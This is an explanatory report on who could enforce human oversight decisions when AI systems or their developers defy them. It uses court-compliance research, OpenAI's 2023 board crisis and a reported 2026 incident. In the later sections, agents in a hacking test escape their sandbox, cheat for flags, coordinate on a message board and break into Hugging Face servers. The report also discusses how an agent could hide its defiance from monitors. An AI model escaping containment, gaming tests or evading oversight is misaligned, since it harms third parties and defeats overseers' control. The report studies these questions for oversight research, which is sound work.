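# Who could enforce human oversight decisions when an AI system defies them

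## What a third-party enforcer is, and why courts depend on them

Human oversight of AI means that people keep the ability to stop, restrict, correct or withdraw an AI system. An order to do any of these things is an *oversight decision*. The *overseer* is whoever has the authority to give the order, whether an engineer at the company that runs the system, the company's board, or a public regulator. The order can fail because the system carries on or finds a way around it, or because the company ignores, weakens or delays it.

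Overseers who cannot enforce a decision themselves need a *third-party enforcer*, someone other than the overseer and the overseen who penalises defiance or makes it impossible. Several groups might do this for AI. Governments and regulators can use their legal powers. Compute providers, which rent out the processors and servers on which AI companies train and run their models, can stop renting to them. Users can spend their money elsewhere. Independent evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety claims, can publish their findings, and rival companies can make their cooperation conditional. The developer, the company that trains a model and usually also runs it, is a third party only when it enforces somebody else's decision. When it decides to shut down its own system and does so, it is both overseer and enforcer.

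Few of these candidates have much experience in the role. But courts have long needed outsiders to help enforce their rulings against governments, and political scientists have explained in fair detail when those outsiders help.

### Judges without money or soldiers

Constitutional review is the power of judges to set aside laws or government acts that conflict with the constitution. Judges don't control public money, as parliaments do, or the police and army, as governments do, so a government that loses a case could in principle carry on as before. The political scientist Georg Vanberg starts from this puzzle in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* and describes governments that did roughly that after losing.

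Legislatures can resist a court ruling without force, by passing new laws. In August 1995 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Bavarian rule requiring a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. Bavaria's premier vowed that the crucifixes would stay, and more than 700,000 people signed a petition against the verdict. That December the Bavarian parliament passed a new rule, supposedly to implement the ruling, under which a cross still hangs in every classroom. If parents object, the school principal looks for a compromise. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house of Congress could not veto the decisions of government agencies on its own. Congress removed such vetoes from a number of statutes, but by 1992 it had put them into more than 200 new ones.

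An ordinary litigant could not get away with this, and *Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* (Staton and Moore, 2011) explains why. When two citizens sign a contract, the state can force either of them to pay. When the state itself makes the promise, nobody can enforce it in the same way. A national court that rules against its own government is therefore in much the same position as an international court that rules against a country.

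Vanberg argues that voters enforce a court's rulings. A government that dislikes a ruling can get the policy it wants by evading the ruling. But many voters value the court as an institution, whatever they think of the particular ruling, and would hold evasion against the government. They can do so only if they know about the ruling, understand roughly what it required, and can see whether the government complied. If enough of them would then withdraw their votes or press their representatives, the government would lose more by evading the ruling than it would gain from the policy. A government that expects this complies, so the voters never have to act.

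*Judicial Policy Implementation in Mexico City and Mérida* (Staton 2004) recounts the case that Vanberg studied most closely. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, tried to persuade the public that some of the constitutional court's decisions could be disobeyed. The campaign seems to have hardened opposition to him, and he eventually accepted a very unwelcome ruling.

Judges can make the same calculation as governments. Vanberg (2004) found that public opinion, the governing majority's interests and the visibility of the conflict all strongly influenced judges' decisions in Germany. A court that expects the government to defy it without anyone noticing has a reason to avoid the conflict.

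A high rate of obedience to court rulings can overstate a court's power. *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel, 2013) illustrates this with an invented example. A government breaks the rules in 90 cases out of 100 and would obey a ruling against it in only five of the 90. People who might sue anticipate this, so they don't bring 80 of the 85 cases in which the government would defy the court. Of the ten cases that reach court, the judges foresee defiance in four and rule for the government. The government obeys five of the six rulings against it. It looks law-abiding and the court looks powerful, even though the government got away with 85 of its 90 violations. Similarly, an AI company would have a good record of obeying shutdown orders if its safety staff never issued one they expected management to reverse.

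### Approval of a court and the power to punish

Vanberg's account treats everything a government might fear from the public as a single penalty. Staton objects that this combines people's willingness to defend a court with their ability to punish a government that defies it. A majority can fully support the court and still have no way to punish the government. Rigged elections are the obvious case, but Staton found a subtler one by comparing two Mexican politicians who lost in the same court within a year.

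President Ernesto Zedillo had refused for more than a year to give the lower house of Congress the records of a fund that took over the bad debts of failed banks. A fugitive banker had claimed that some of those debts paid for an illegal $25 million contribution to the 1994 campaign of Zedillo's party, the PRI. On August 24, 2000, the supreme court ordered him to hand over the records within thirty days. Zedillo ordered their release within hours.

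Victor Cervera, the PRI governor of Yucatán, was fighting over who would run the state's next election. The federal electoral tribunal had appointed an electoral council, but Cervera withheld its budget of 38 million pesos while party activists kept its members out of their building. In the spring of 2001, the supreme court ordered him to carry out the tribunal's rulings in full by April 16. Cervera promised to comply, let the deadline pass, and released the money on April 28, a month before the vote.

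The usual explanations do not account well for the difference between the two cases. The press covered both heavily, and both orders were clear, one to hand over records and the other to release money. Both men had a lot at stake. The court was about as popular in Yucatán as in the country at large. In Yucatán, 52 percent of those polled thought it had behaved well in the dispute, and nationwide 50 percent approved of it. In Staton's reading, the cases differed in what the public could take away from each man. About 73 percent of PRI supporters, Cervera's own voters, rated the governor's conduct good or very good. Most of the people who disapproved would have voted for the other side anyway. Among likely voters who had not yet picked a candidate, 59 percent called his conduct fair or better and only 24 percent called it poor.

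Zedillo's situation is odder because voters could no longer punish him at the polls. The PRI had already lost the presidential election, and he was leaving office. But he wanted to be remembered as the president who made Mexico democratic, and defying the supreme court would have spoiled that. The public could punish defiance only because he cared about his reputation.

Two cases cannot settle much, and Staton acknowledges their weaknesses. The Yucatán poll took place a week after Cervera had released the money, which may have softened opinion. Zedillo may also have believed in obeying courts and never considered doing otherwise. The distinction between willingness and capacity still holds, because it rests on logic more than on the evidence from Mexico.

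How willing voters are to punish a leader who defies a court is disputed. Amanda Driscoll, Michael Nelson and Jay Krehbiel ran survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary. Respondents read about a leader who pushed ahead with a legally doubtful pandemic measure, such as approving a vaccine early, and were told at random that a court had either upheld the measure or struck it down. A ruling against the leader lowered support in the United States and Germany, but not in Poland and Hungary, where governments had remade the courts and people did not think them independent. In *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (Grossmann 2025), Nelson added that the effect was not enormous and that the loss of support has to come from a leader's own supporters, since opponents are already unhappy.

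O'Donohue (2025), in *Public Opinion Won't Protect the Courts*, doubts that the public will defend courts against leaders who defy them. In American polls, 82 percent of adults said that a president should obey federal court rulings even when he disagrees with them. But 40 percent of adults, and 76 percent of Republicans, agreed that President Trump should keep deporting people despite a court order to stop. In El Salvador, 83 percent of people said in 2018 that a president would not be justified in dissolving the highest court, even in very difficult times. Three years later, President Nayib Bukele fired all the judges of its constitutional chamber, and over 70 percent approved. There is also some evidence that threatening defiance can increase a leader's support. Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming (2024), in *Executives Strike Back*, found this among Americans who read about a leader of their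 own party threatening to ignore the Supreme Court.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because deportation is more central to most people's politics than an early vaccine. Voters will probably defend a court when they have to give up little, but fewer will do so as the sacrifice grows. O'Donohue puts more trust in organised groups. When the Israeli government tried to curb the courts in 2023, trade unions, law firms, business leaders and military reservists all put pressure on it. The prime minister was not persuaded, but the defence minister broke with him and called for a halt. Most of the candidates for enforcing oversight of AI are also organisations, and each has something specific it could withhold. That may put them in a better position than a scattered public, provided they are willing to withhold it.

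### From courts to AI systems

The comparison with courts applies to AI in two ways, because either the system or the company can disobey. *Defiance by the system* means that an AI system keeps acting against an oversight decision or works around it. The system most likely to do this is an AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. *Defiance by the developer* means that the company running the system ignores, weakens or delays the decision.

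| Part | Court case | Defiance by the system | Defiance by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Constitutional court | Staff responsible for the system | The company's board, or a regulator |
| Oversight decision | Ruling | Order to halt an AI agent | Order to withdraw a model |
| Defier | Government | The AI agent | The company |
| Possible enforcer | Voters | Compute provider that hosts the agent | Government, customers, compute provider |

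The court cases are quite similar to a developer defying an order. A company, like a government, consists of people who read the order, have their own interests and can work out the consequences of disobeying. A company could easily do the equivalent of Bavaria's new school rule by responding to an order to restrict a model with a restriction that exists only on paper.

Defiance by the system fits less well, first because an enforcer may not know what happened. Everyone in Yucatán knew who was holding back the money, but an outsider who sees strange activity coming from a rented server may not know that an AI agent is behind it, let alone which agent or whose. Identifying the agent and who is responsible for it is called *attribution*, and without it an enforcer has nobody to act against. The two kinds of defiance can also overlap. If an agent ignores an order and its developer finds out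 but keeps it running because a customer is waiting, the system has defied the order first and the company second. An enforcer that can put pressure on the company may be able to do nothing about the agent directly.

### What it takes to deter

*Deterrence* prevents defiance by threatening a loss that the defier cares about. Staton describes a family of theories that explain compliance by weighing its costs against its benefits, and for a single threat the comparison fits on one line. Write *b* for the gain from defying, *p* for the chance that somebody discovers the defiance and attributes it correctly, *q* for the chance that the enforcer then acts, and *s* for the loss if it does. An actor that weighs consequences complies when

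*b* < *p* × *q* × *s*

Suppose that defiance is worth 10 to a company, that the enforcer acts in 40 percent of the cases it learns about (*q* = 0.4), and that the penalty is 40. If the chance of discovery and attribution is 0.5, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the company gains by defying. If the chance is 0.8, the expected loss is 12.8 and the company is better off complying. The break-even chance is 0.625. Better information can therefore deter defiance even if the penalty and the enforcer's resolve stay the same.

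Better information is not always enough. If the enforcer acts in only one case out of five, the expected loss is 8 even when discovery is certain. Poor attribution can also reduce the expected loss, even when the detection rate is high. If outsiders notice 80 percent of incidents but trace only 60 percent of those to the right system and company, *p* is 0.48. With *q* back at 0.4, the expected loss falls to about 7.7.

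Vanberg's visibility corresponds to *p*, Staton's willingness to punish to *q*, and the capacity to punish to *s*. In Yucatán, *p* was close to 1 because the newspapers reported every move, but Cervera could still delay without much risk because few of the people who might have punished him had both the wish and the means.

The inequality holds only if the defier compares outcomes before it acts and believes the threat, because *p*, *q* and *s* are the defier's own estimates. The threatened loss must matter to the defier, as Zedillo's reputation mattered to Zedillo. It must also be additional to anything the defier would lose by obeying. If the oversight decision is an order to shut a system down for good, threatening to shut it down for disobeying adds nothing, so *s* is zero. A system that wanted to keep running would then have good reason to defy the order.

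A developer meets these requirements reasonably well. It has revenue, contracts and a legal department, and its executives have careers to protect. An AI system may not meet any of them. It may have no stable aims that a penalty could frustrate, and it may not weigh consequences in the relevant sense. It may also be disobeying by mistake, because it misread the order or gave more weight to an earlier instruction, and a threat would not correct that. If a system does respond to threats, it may respond by hiding its disobedience. Staton notes that politicians try to shape what the public knows about their disputes with courts. Cervera presented the quarrel as a defence of Yucatán against the capital, in a state where nearly 38 percent of people thought it should be an independent country. An agent with access to the records of its own activity could go further and lower *p* directly.

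### Taking away the means

*Incapacitation* ends defiance by removing the means to act. For an AI system, the means are mostly processors to run on, a network connection, passwords and access keys, and money to pay for more of these. An agent without a running computer can do nothing, whether it dreaded that outcome, failed to foresee it or has no attitudes at all. Incapacitation therefore does not depend on the defier weighing consequences.

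Cervera kept the electoral council's members from their budget and building, so they could not prepare the election properly, however determined they were.

A third-party enforcer must control something that the AI system cannot replace, and must cut it off before the system, or somebody helping it, finds a substitute. A compute provider can switch off its own servers, but not a copy of the system that is already running on somebody else's. The provider also has to know which account the rogue agent is using. Switching off a server may stop a hospital's software as well as the agent, and a provider that fears this will be less willing to act.

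The same act can both incapacitate and deter. Closing a developer's account with its compute provider stops the agents running there, and the prospect of closure gives the developer a reason to obey. An enforcer can therefore use either approach against a defiant developer, but it would be unwise to rely on anything except incapacitation against a defiant system, at least until someone can show that the system reliably responds to threats and does not just learn to hide its defiance.

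### What to ask of a candidate

Five questions follow from all this, and they apply to every candidate alike.

An enforcer can punish defiance only if it knows that an overseer made a decision, that someone defied that decision, and who did so. Carrubba and Gabel compare an international court to a fire alarm, because other governments learn from its rulings about violations they might have missed. Overseers of AI may have no such alarm, because many of their decisions are internal to a company and outsiders may never hear of them.

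A third-party enforcer must be willing to act. Saying that oversight matters is weak evidence of that willingness, as the polls on courts show. Willingness depends more on what the enforcer would face if it acted, such as losing a customer or a service, or quarreling with a powerful company or an ally. Some candidates would also gain from acting, which makes them more willing but less trustworthy. If one enforcer's penalty is too small by itself, several may have to act together.

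*Could it act in time?* Cervera complied in the end, but by then the council had lost much of the time it needed. Nelson described a similar problem to Grossmann with American aid programmes that the government closed while lawsuits were pending, since nobody can go back and give patients the medicine they missed. AI agents act faster than governments, so a remedy that takes months may work in a dispute with a company but be useless against an agent.

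*Who could capture it?* An enforcer is captured when it comes to serve the party it should punish. This can happen through money or through dependence, as when a customer cannot manage without the product. It can also happen when the enforcer learns about incidents only from the developer, which can choose what to disclose. Persuasion works too. Cervera's appeal to regional pride is a fair example, since it reached the voters who could have punished the delay.

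A candidate enforcer may use great force in a real case without backing an overseer's decision. It may have been enforcing its own rules, serving its own interests, or siding with the defier, as most Salvadorans did. Vanberg describes a case in Russia where this was easy to miss. Regional governments had been ignoring the Constitutional Court, in one case refusing even to publish its rulings, and in late 2001 President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law with strict deadlines for compliance. The law's penalties applied only to the regions, which were also Putin's opponents in a struggle over their autonomy, and not to federal institutions that ignored the court. Putin could therefore look like the strong third party the court had lacked while serving his own interests.

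## OpenAI's board in 2023: overseers whom nobody backed

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were giving up their seats. The directors were the highest overseers at a leading AI developer and had full legal authority to choose who ran it. But when managers and staff refused to accept their choice, no outsider with real power over the company took the board's side. No AI system disobeyed anyone in this case, and the board had not ordered anybody to halt or withdraw a model.

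OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and reorganised in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no shares, as OpenAI (2023) pointed out when it announced the dismissal. They could therefore overrule investors without losing money, but they could not compel people who were free to leave.

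### Five days in November

Much of what is now known about the decision comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, brought in 2024 over its turn towards profit. The case put most of the people involved under oath. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he waited until several directors had left and the majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

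The public learned almost none of this. In Friday's announcement the directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, that this hindered their work, and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

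Executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Helen Toner, an independent director, said it would be consistent. By Monday the board had also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. By the end of that day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday the board agreed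 to rehire Altman. On November 29 OpenAI confirmed a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, of whom only D'Angelo had sat on the old one. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the new board.

### What the third parties could lose and withhold

The dispute was between the board and its chief executive, so OpenAI's employees were third parties. Most of them probably knew little beyond the board's announcement and what their managers told them. They also had money at stake, because Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a purchase of their shares that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December. With Altman gone, the buyers might have withdrawn.

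The employees could withhold their labour, and the board could not have replaced nearly the whole workforce. Resigning usually means losing money, but Microsoft removed much of that risk. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal the company had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire the employees. The American Bazaar put the estimated cost at nearly $25 billion, while *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) put it at up to $29 billion.

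The 97 percent of OpenAI employees who signed the letter may have done so out of conviction. But Fortune had heard that a venture capital firm helped draft it, and Toner later said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

The investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but they could refuse to put in more money. Without Altman and Brockman, their stakes might have fallen to zero, according to Fortune, so they lobbied for Altman's return throughout.

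Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its compute provider, a combination also found between other cloud companies and AI developers. It had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and a memo to its own board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion. It had also diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams, which Nadella testified meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", as GeekWire reported. Yet he had no warning of Altman's dismissal. Afterwards, he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, according to the account of his testimony in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

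Microsoft could withhold money, processors and, that week, jobs. It could have backed the board by refusing to hire anyone from OpenAI. Nadella feared that Altman and Brockman would then start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI, so refusing might not have saved the board. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted to help the directors get control of their employees.

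Microsoft's job offer had the opposite effect. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. Directors who think a company is in the wrong hands might accept its collapse if that stopped the work. But the board controlled a legal entity, and almost everything that made it valuable could move to Microsoft. Microsoft was ready to hire the staff and already had the computers and access to the technology, so the work would have continued inside a company over which the nonprofit had no authority.

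Customers played a smaller part. They knew only what they read in the newspapers, and those who had built products on OpenAI's models stood to lose a service they needed. They could have switched to a competitor, but Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single customer. Government officials seem to have done nothing that affected the outcome. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they had some standing to ask questions, but such an inquiry takes far longer than the five days the dispute lasted.

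The board's closest thing to an ally was Anthropic, a rival developer. Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more receptive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Anthropic would have had a stake in the outcome, since the merger would have given it control of its main rival.

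### Money or missing reasons

One explanation for the board's defeat is that everyone with power over OpenAI had money tied to Altman, whom the board had dismissed. The share sale and Microsoft's projected return both fit this. So does the behaviour of Murati and Sutskever, who knew the case against Altman best but signed the letter to bring him back. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and in testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) she still described him as telling one person one thing and another the opposite.

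That does not prove money motivated them. Sutskever testified he had not been worried about losing his shares. His lawyer would not let him say what they were worth, but ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that at the trial he estimated his current stake at about $7 billion. He also said he did not want OpenAI destroyed, and people can want to save a company they helped build whether or not they own part of it.

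The other explanation is that the board gave no reasons that anyone else could judge. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to review the affair, found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had passed on several of Murati's accusations without checking them with the people concerned, and had expected the employees not to feel strongly either way. In a letter quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, employees told the directors that they were incapable of overseeing the company.

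OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, under a board that had already reinstated Altman, so they warrant some caution. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and had described their reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the decision to remove him arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

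A loss of trust is hard to demonstrate to outsiders over a weekend. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour, as Newsday reported. She had given examples in May 2024. The directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), and she said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If true, this was serious whether or not the products were safe, because a misinformed board cannot know when to step in. But the examples came six months after the firing, too late to help the board. The directors had acted in secret because warning Altman would have given him time to organise.

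Altman kept his job after Toner's interview and after the trial. This is only weak evidence that earlier disclosure would have changed nothing, because by then the old board had gone and there was no decision left to support. The investors' interests and the board's failure to explain itself probably account for different parts of the defeat. Microsoft and the other investors would have lost a great deal by backing the board, however good its reasons were. The lack of stated reasons helps to explain why hardly any employees dissented. If the directors had published a few documented examples on the first day, they might have kept some of the staff on their side and gained time for a proper inquiry, but they would still have faced opposition from Microsoft.

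That week, the third parties enforced their demands against the board, which was meant to be the overseer. The employees' threat was specific and believable, and the board cared about what it stood to lose, so the threat met the conditions for deterrence better than anything the board could threaten in return.

An AI agent owns no shares and cannot resign, so much of this does not apply when the system itself defies its overseers. But a board that ordered a profitable model offline would face employees, investors and a compute provider who would all lose money, whether or not the model resisted. The board would also need some of those employees to carry out the order.

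### OpenAI's governance since

Microsoft, which had just thwarted the old directors, advised on their replacements and had some influence over the choice. In a text thread with Altman in November 2023, its executives discussed possible candidates. Nadella objected to two of them, including Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, because of their ties to competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that OpenAI's side had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them.

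Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. A larger board with more corporate experience would probably handle a dismissal better than the old one. It might consult the main investors first, hear the executive's side and publish reasons that others could check. These changes would help with the lack of explanation, but they do little about the financial pressure on the board.

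In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still governs the company and owns about 22.5 percent of it. Microsoft owns slightly more, and employees and other investors own about 54 percent. The foundation's wealth now depends heavily on the company's value, so a decision that hurt the company would also cost the foundation money. As of May 2026, Taylor chaired both boards, and seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chaired the safety committee. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

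The restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so Microsoft has even more to lose if OpenAI does badly. But under a deal announced in 2026, described by GeekWire, OpenAI can now offer its products on any cloud, and Amazon quickly began to sell them. Microsoft is therefore less able to decide a dispute alone than it was in 2023. If it wanted to back the board by withholding computing power, the other providers would have to withhold it too.

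Outside legal pressure has not achieved much so far. Musk sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had filed too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were involved in the 2025 restructuring, look like better candidates to back a future board, since they have legal powers and no shares to protect. They would still need time and a reason they could examine. An order from Kolter's committee to stop a specific release because of a specific test result would give them more to examine than a complaint about candour.

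Employees and investors would have much the same reasons to resist the board as they had in 2023. A board that remembers this may avoid such a fight, as judges do when they expect a government to ignore their rulings.

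## Developers: OpenAI's response to the agents that escaped its tests in 2026

OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because they could not stop people from leaving. A developer has more power over an AI model than a board has over its staff. The model runs on processors that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can halt it, retrain it or delete it. No other candidate enforcer has such direct control. But the developer is usually also the overseer, so enforcement depends on its own staff noticing a problem and accepting the consequences of stopping the model. In July 2026 OpenAI had to use these powers against AI agents that had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers.

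### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent attacks a piece of practice software and retrieves hidden data, called the flag, to prove that it got in. The models ran without the safeguards used in the customer versions, because those would have hidden what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a closed environment with no internet access.

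Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. Stuck agents began looking for other ways to pass. On July 8 they got out of the test environment and onto the internet.

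The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI allowed to read the records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. Some agents assigned work to the others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base.

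The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Many had already worked out the flag by cheating. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them if they had cheated. Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find out how that check worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

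The agents worked around a restriction, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They did not defy a shutdown order, because nobody had given one. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. A few refused, and some destroyed material to keep others from moving private data.

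### Who noticed and who stopped it

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before July 8. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on, the main ones taken from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
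| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An outage caused by the agents, and evidence that somebody had taken administrator access | Staff rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's own network | Staff began stopping the tests |

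The June decision to let the test run is the most troubling, because the responders knew which test was responsible and could have ended it. They may not have been alarmed because a hacking test looks much like real hacking.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on July 13, and METR's reading of the agents' records supports that date. But METR also found that a large share of the agents, including every central coordinator it had identified, had stopped running around the start of July 12, for reasons the investigators did not know. Hugging Face may therefore have shut out an attack that was already weakening.

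Accounts also differ somewhat on how OpenAI learned that the agents were its own. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, relays a Reuters account in which staff found the evidence in system logs on the weekend of July 18. OpenAI says that the alert on Sunday, July 19 did not at first seem connected to Hugging Face, which it had contacted two days earlier only as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. According to the talk, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the agents were its own. The technical report is broadly consistent with the talk and dates the discovery to July 20. It adds that Hugging Face's own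 investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI.

In *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counted roughly ten days between escape and attribution. The gap was twelve days if measured from OpenAI's own date for the first internet access. Hugging Face could shut the agents out but could not tell whose they were, while OpenAI had the agents' complete records but did not know to look for a break-in at Hugging Face. Attribution required evidence from both companies, and they compared notes only because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and OpenAI had found the stolen credentials.

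### What OpenAI did to the models

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym tests soon after the July 19 alert and blocked the test altogether on July 20. Finding every copy of the models took longer. The main model involved was a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release. By July 23 the company believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models and had secured their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of others derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

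Even with full authority over the models, OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to shut down all the copies. In August it was still developing tools to find and halt tests across the company. Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm suggests that this problem is common, since nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly technical capacity in cases involving AI agents, and mostly legal or institutional capacity in cases of informational or economic harm.

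OpenAI moved the main model's weights to restricted storage instead of deleting them, which preserves evidence but also lets the company use the model again. It kept selling the other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol. That decision is defensible because Sol played a much smaller part, and OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. But the model that OpenAI put in storage had no paying customers, so the case is weak evidence of whether a developer would withdraw a model that had them.

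The rules for testing changed more. OpenAI already used automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at Sol's level or above trains or takes a test with access to tools. The monitors need a lot of computing power, about 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models they watch, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since the company had improved the monitors with hindsight.

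If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive, they are now also expected to pause the activity. In June, responders could let a test continue without showing that it was safe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the new pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's account people still have to carry it out. OpenAI was working on a way to end tests when nobody responds.

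### Astra and the August slowdown

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In late August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, Altman attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack. But when OpenAI announced its new safeguards on August 18, it told reporters that they were not a direct reaction to the attack, according to Fortune (2026). It also cited Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the attack.

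On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Fortune reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI slowed the release and paused much of the work, but Astra training and tests that met the new security requirements continued, and other work resumed as it moved into more secure environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the finished model, appeared on September 3, less than four weeks after the restrictions began.

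This could mean that OpenAI fixed the main problems quickly, or that its commitment to pause was not very demanding. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI set the threshold itself and decided which work to pause and when to resume it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, called the pause a positive sign. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and called the existing ones ad hoc.

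More incidents came to light in the autumn. *More agents go rogue* (Hof, 2026) reports that in September a researcher linked at least two OpenAI agents to a group that had hacked a government agency. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the same week.

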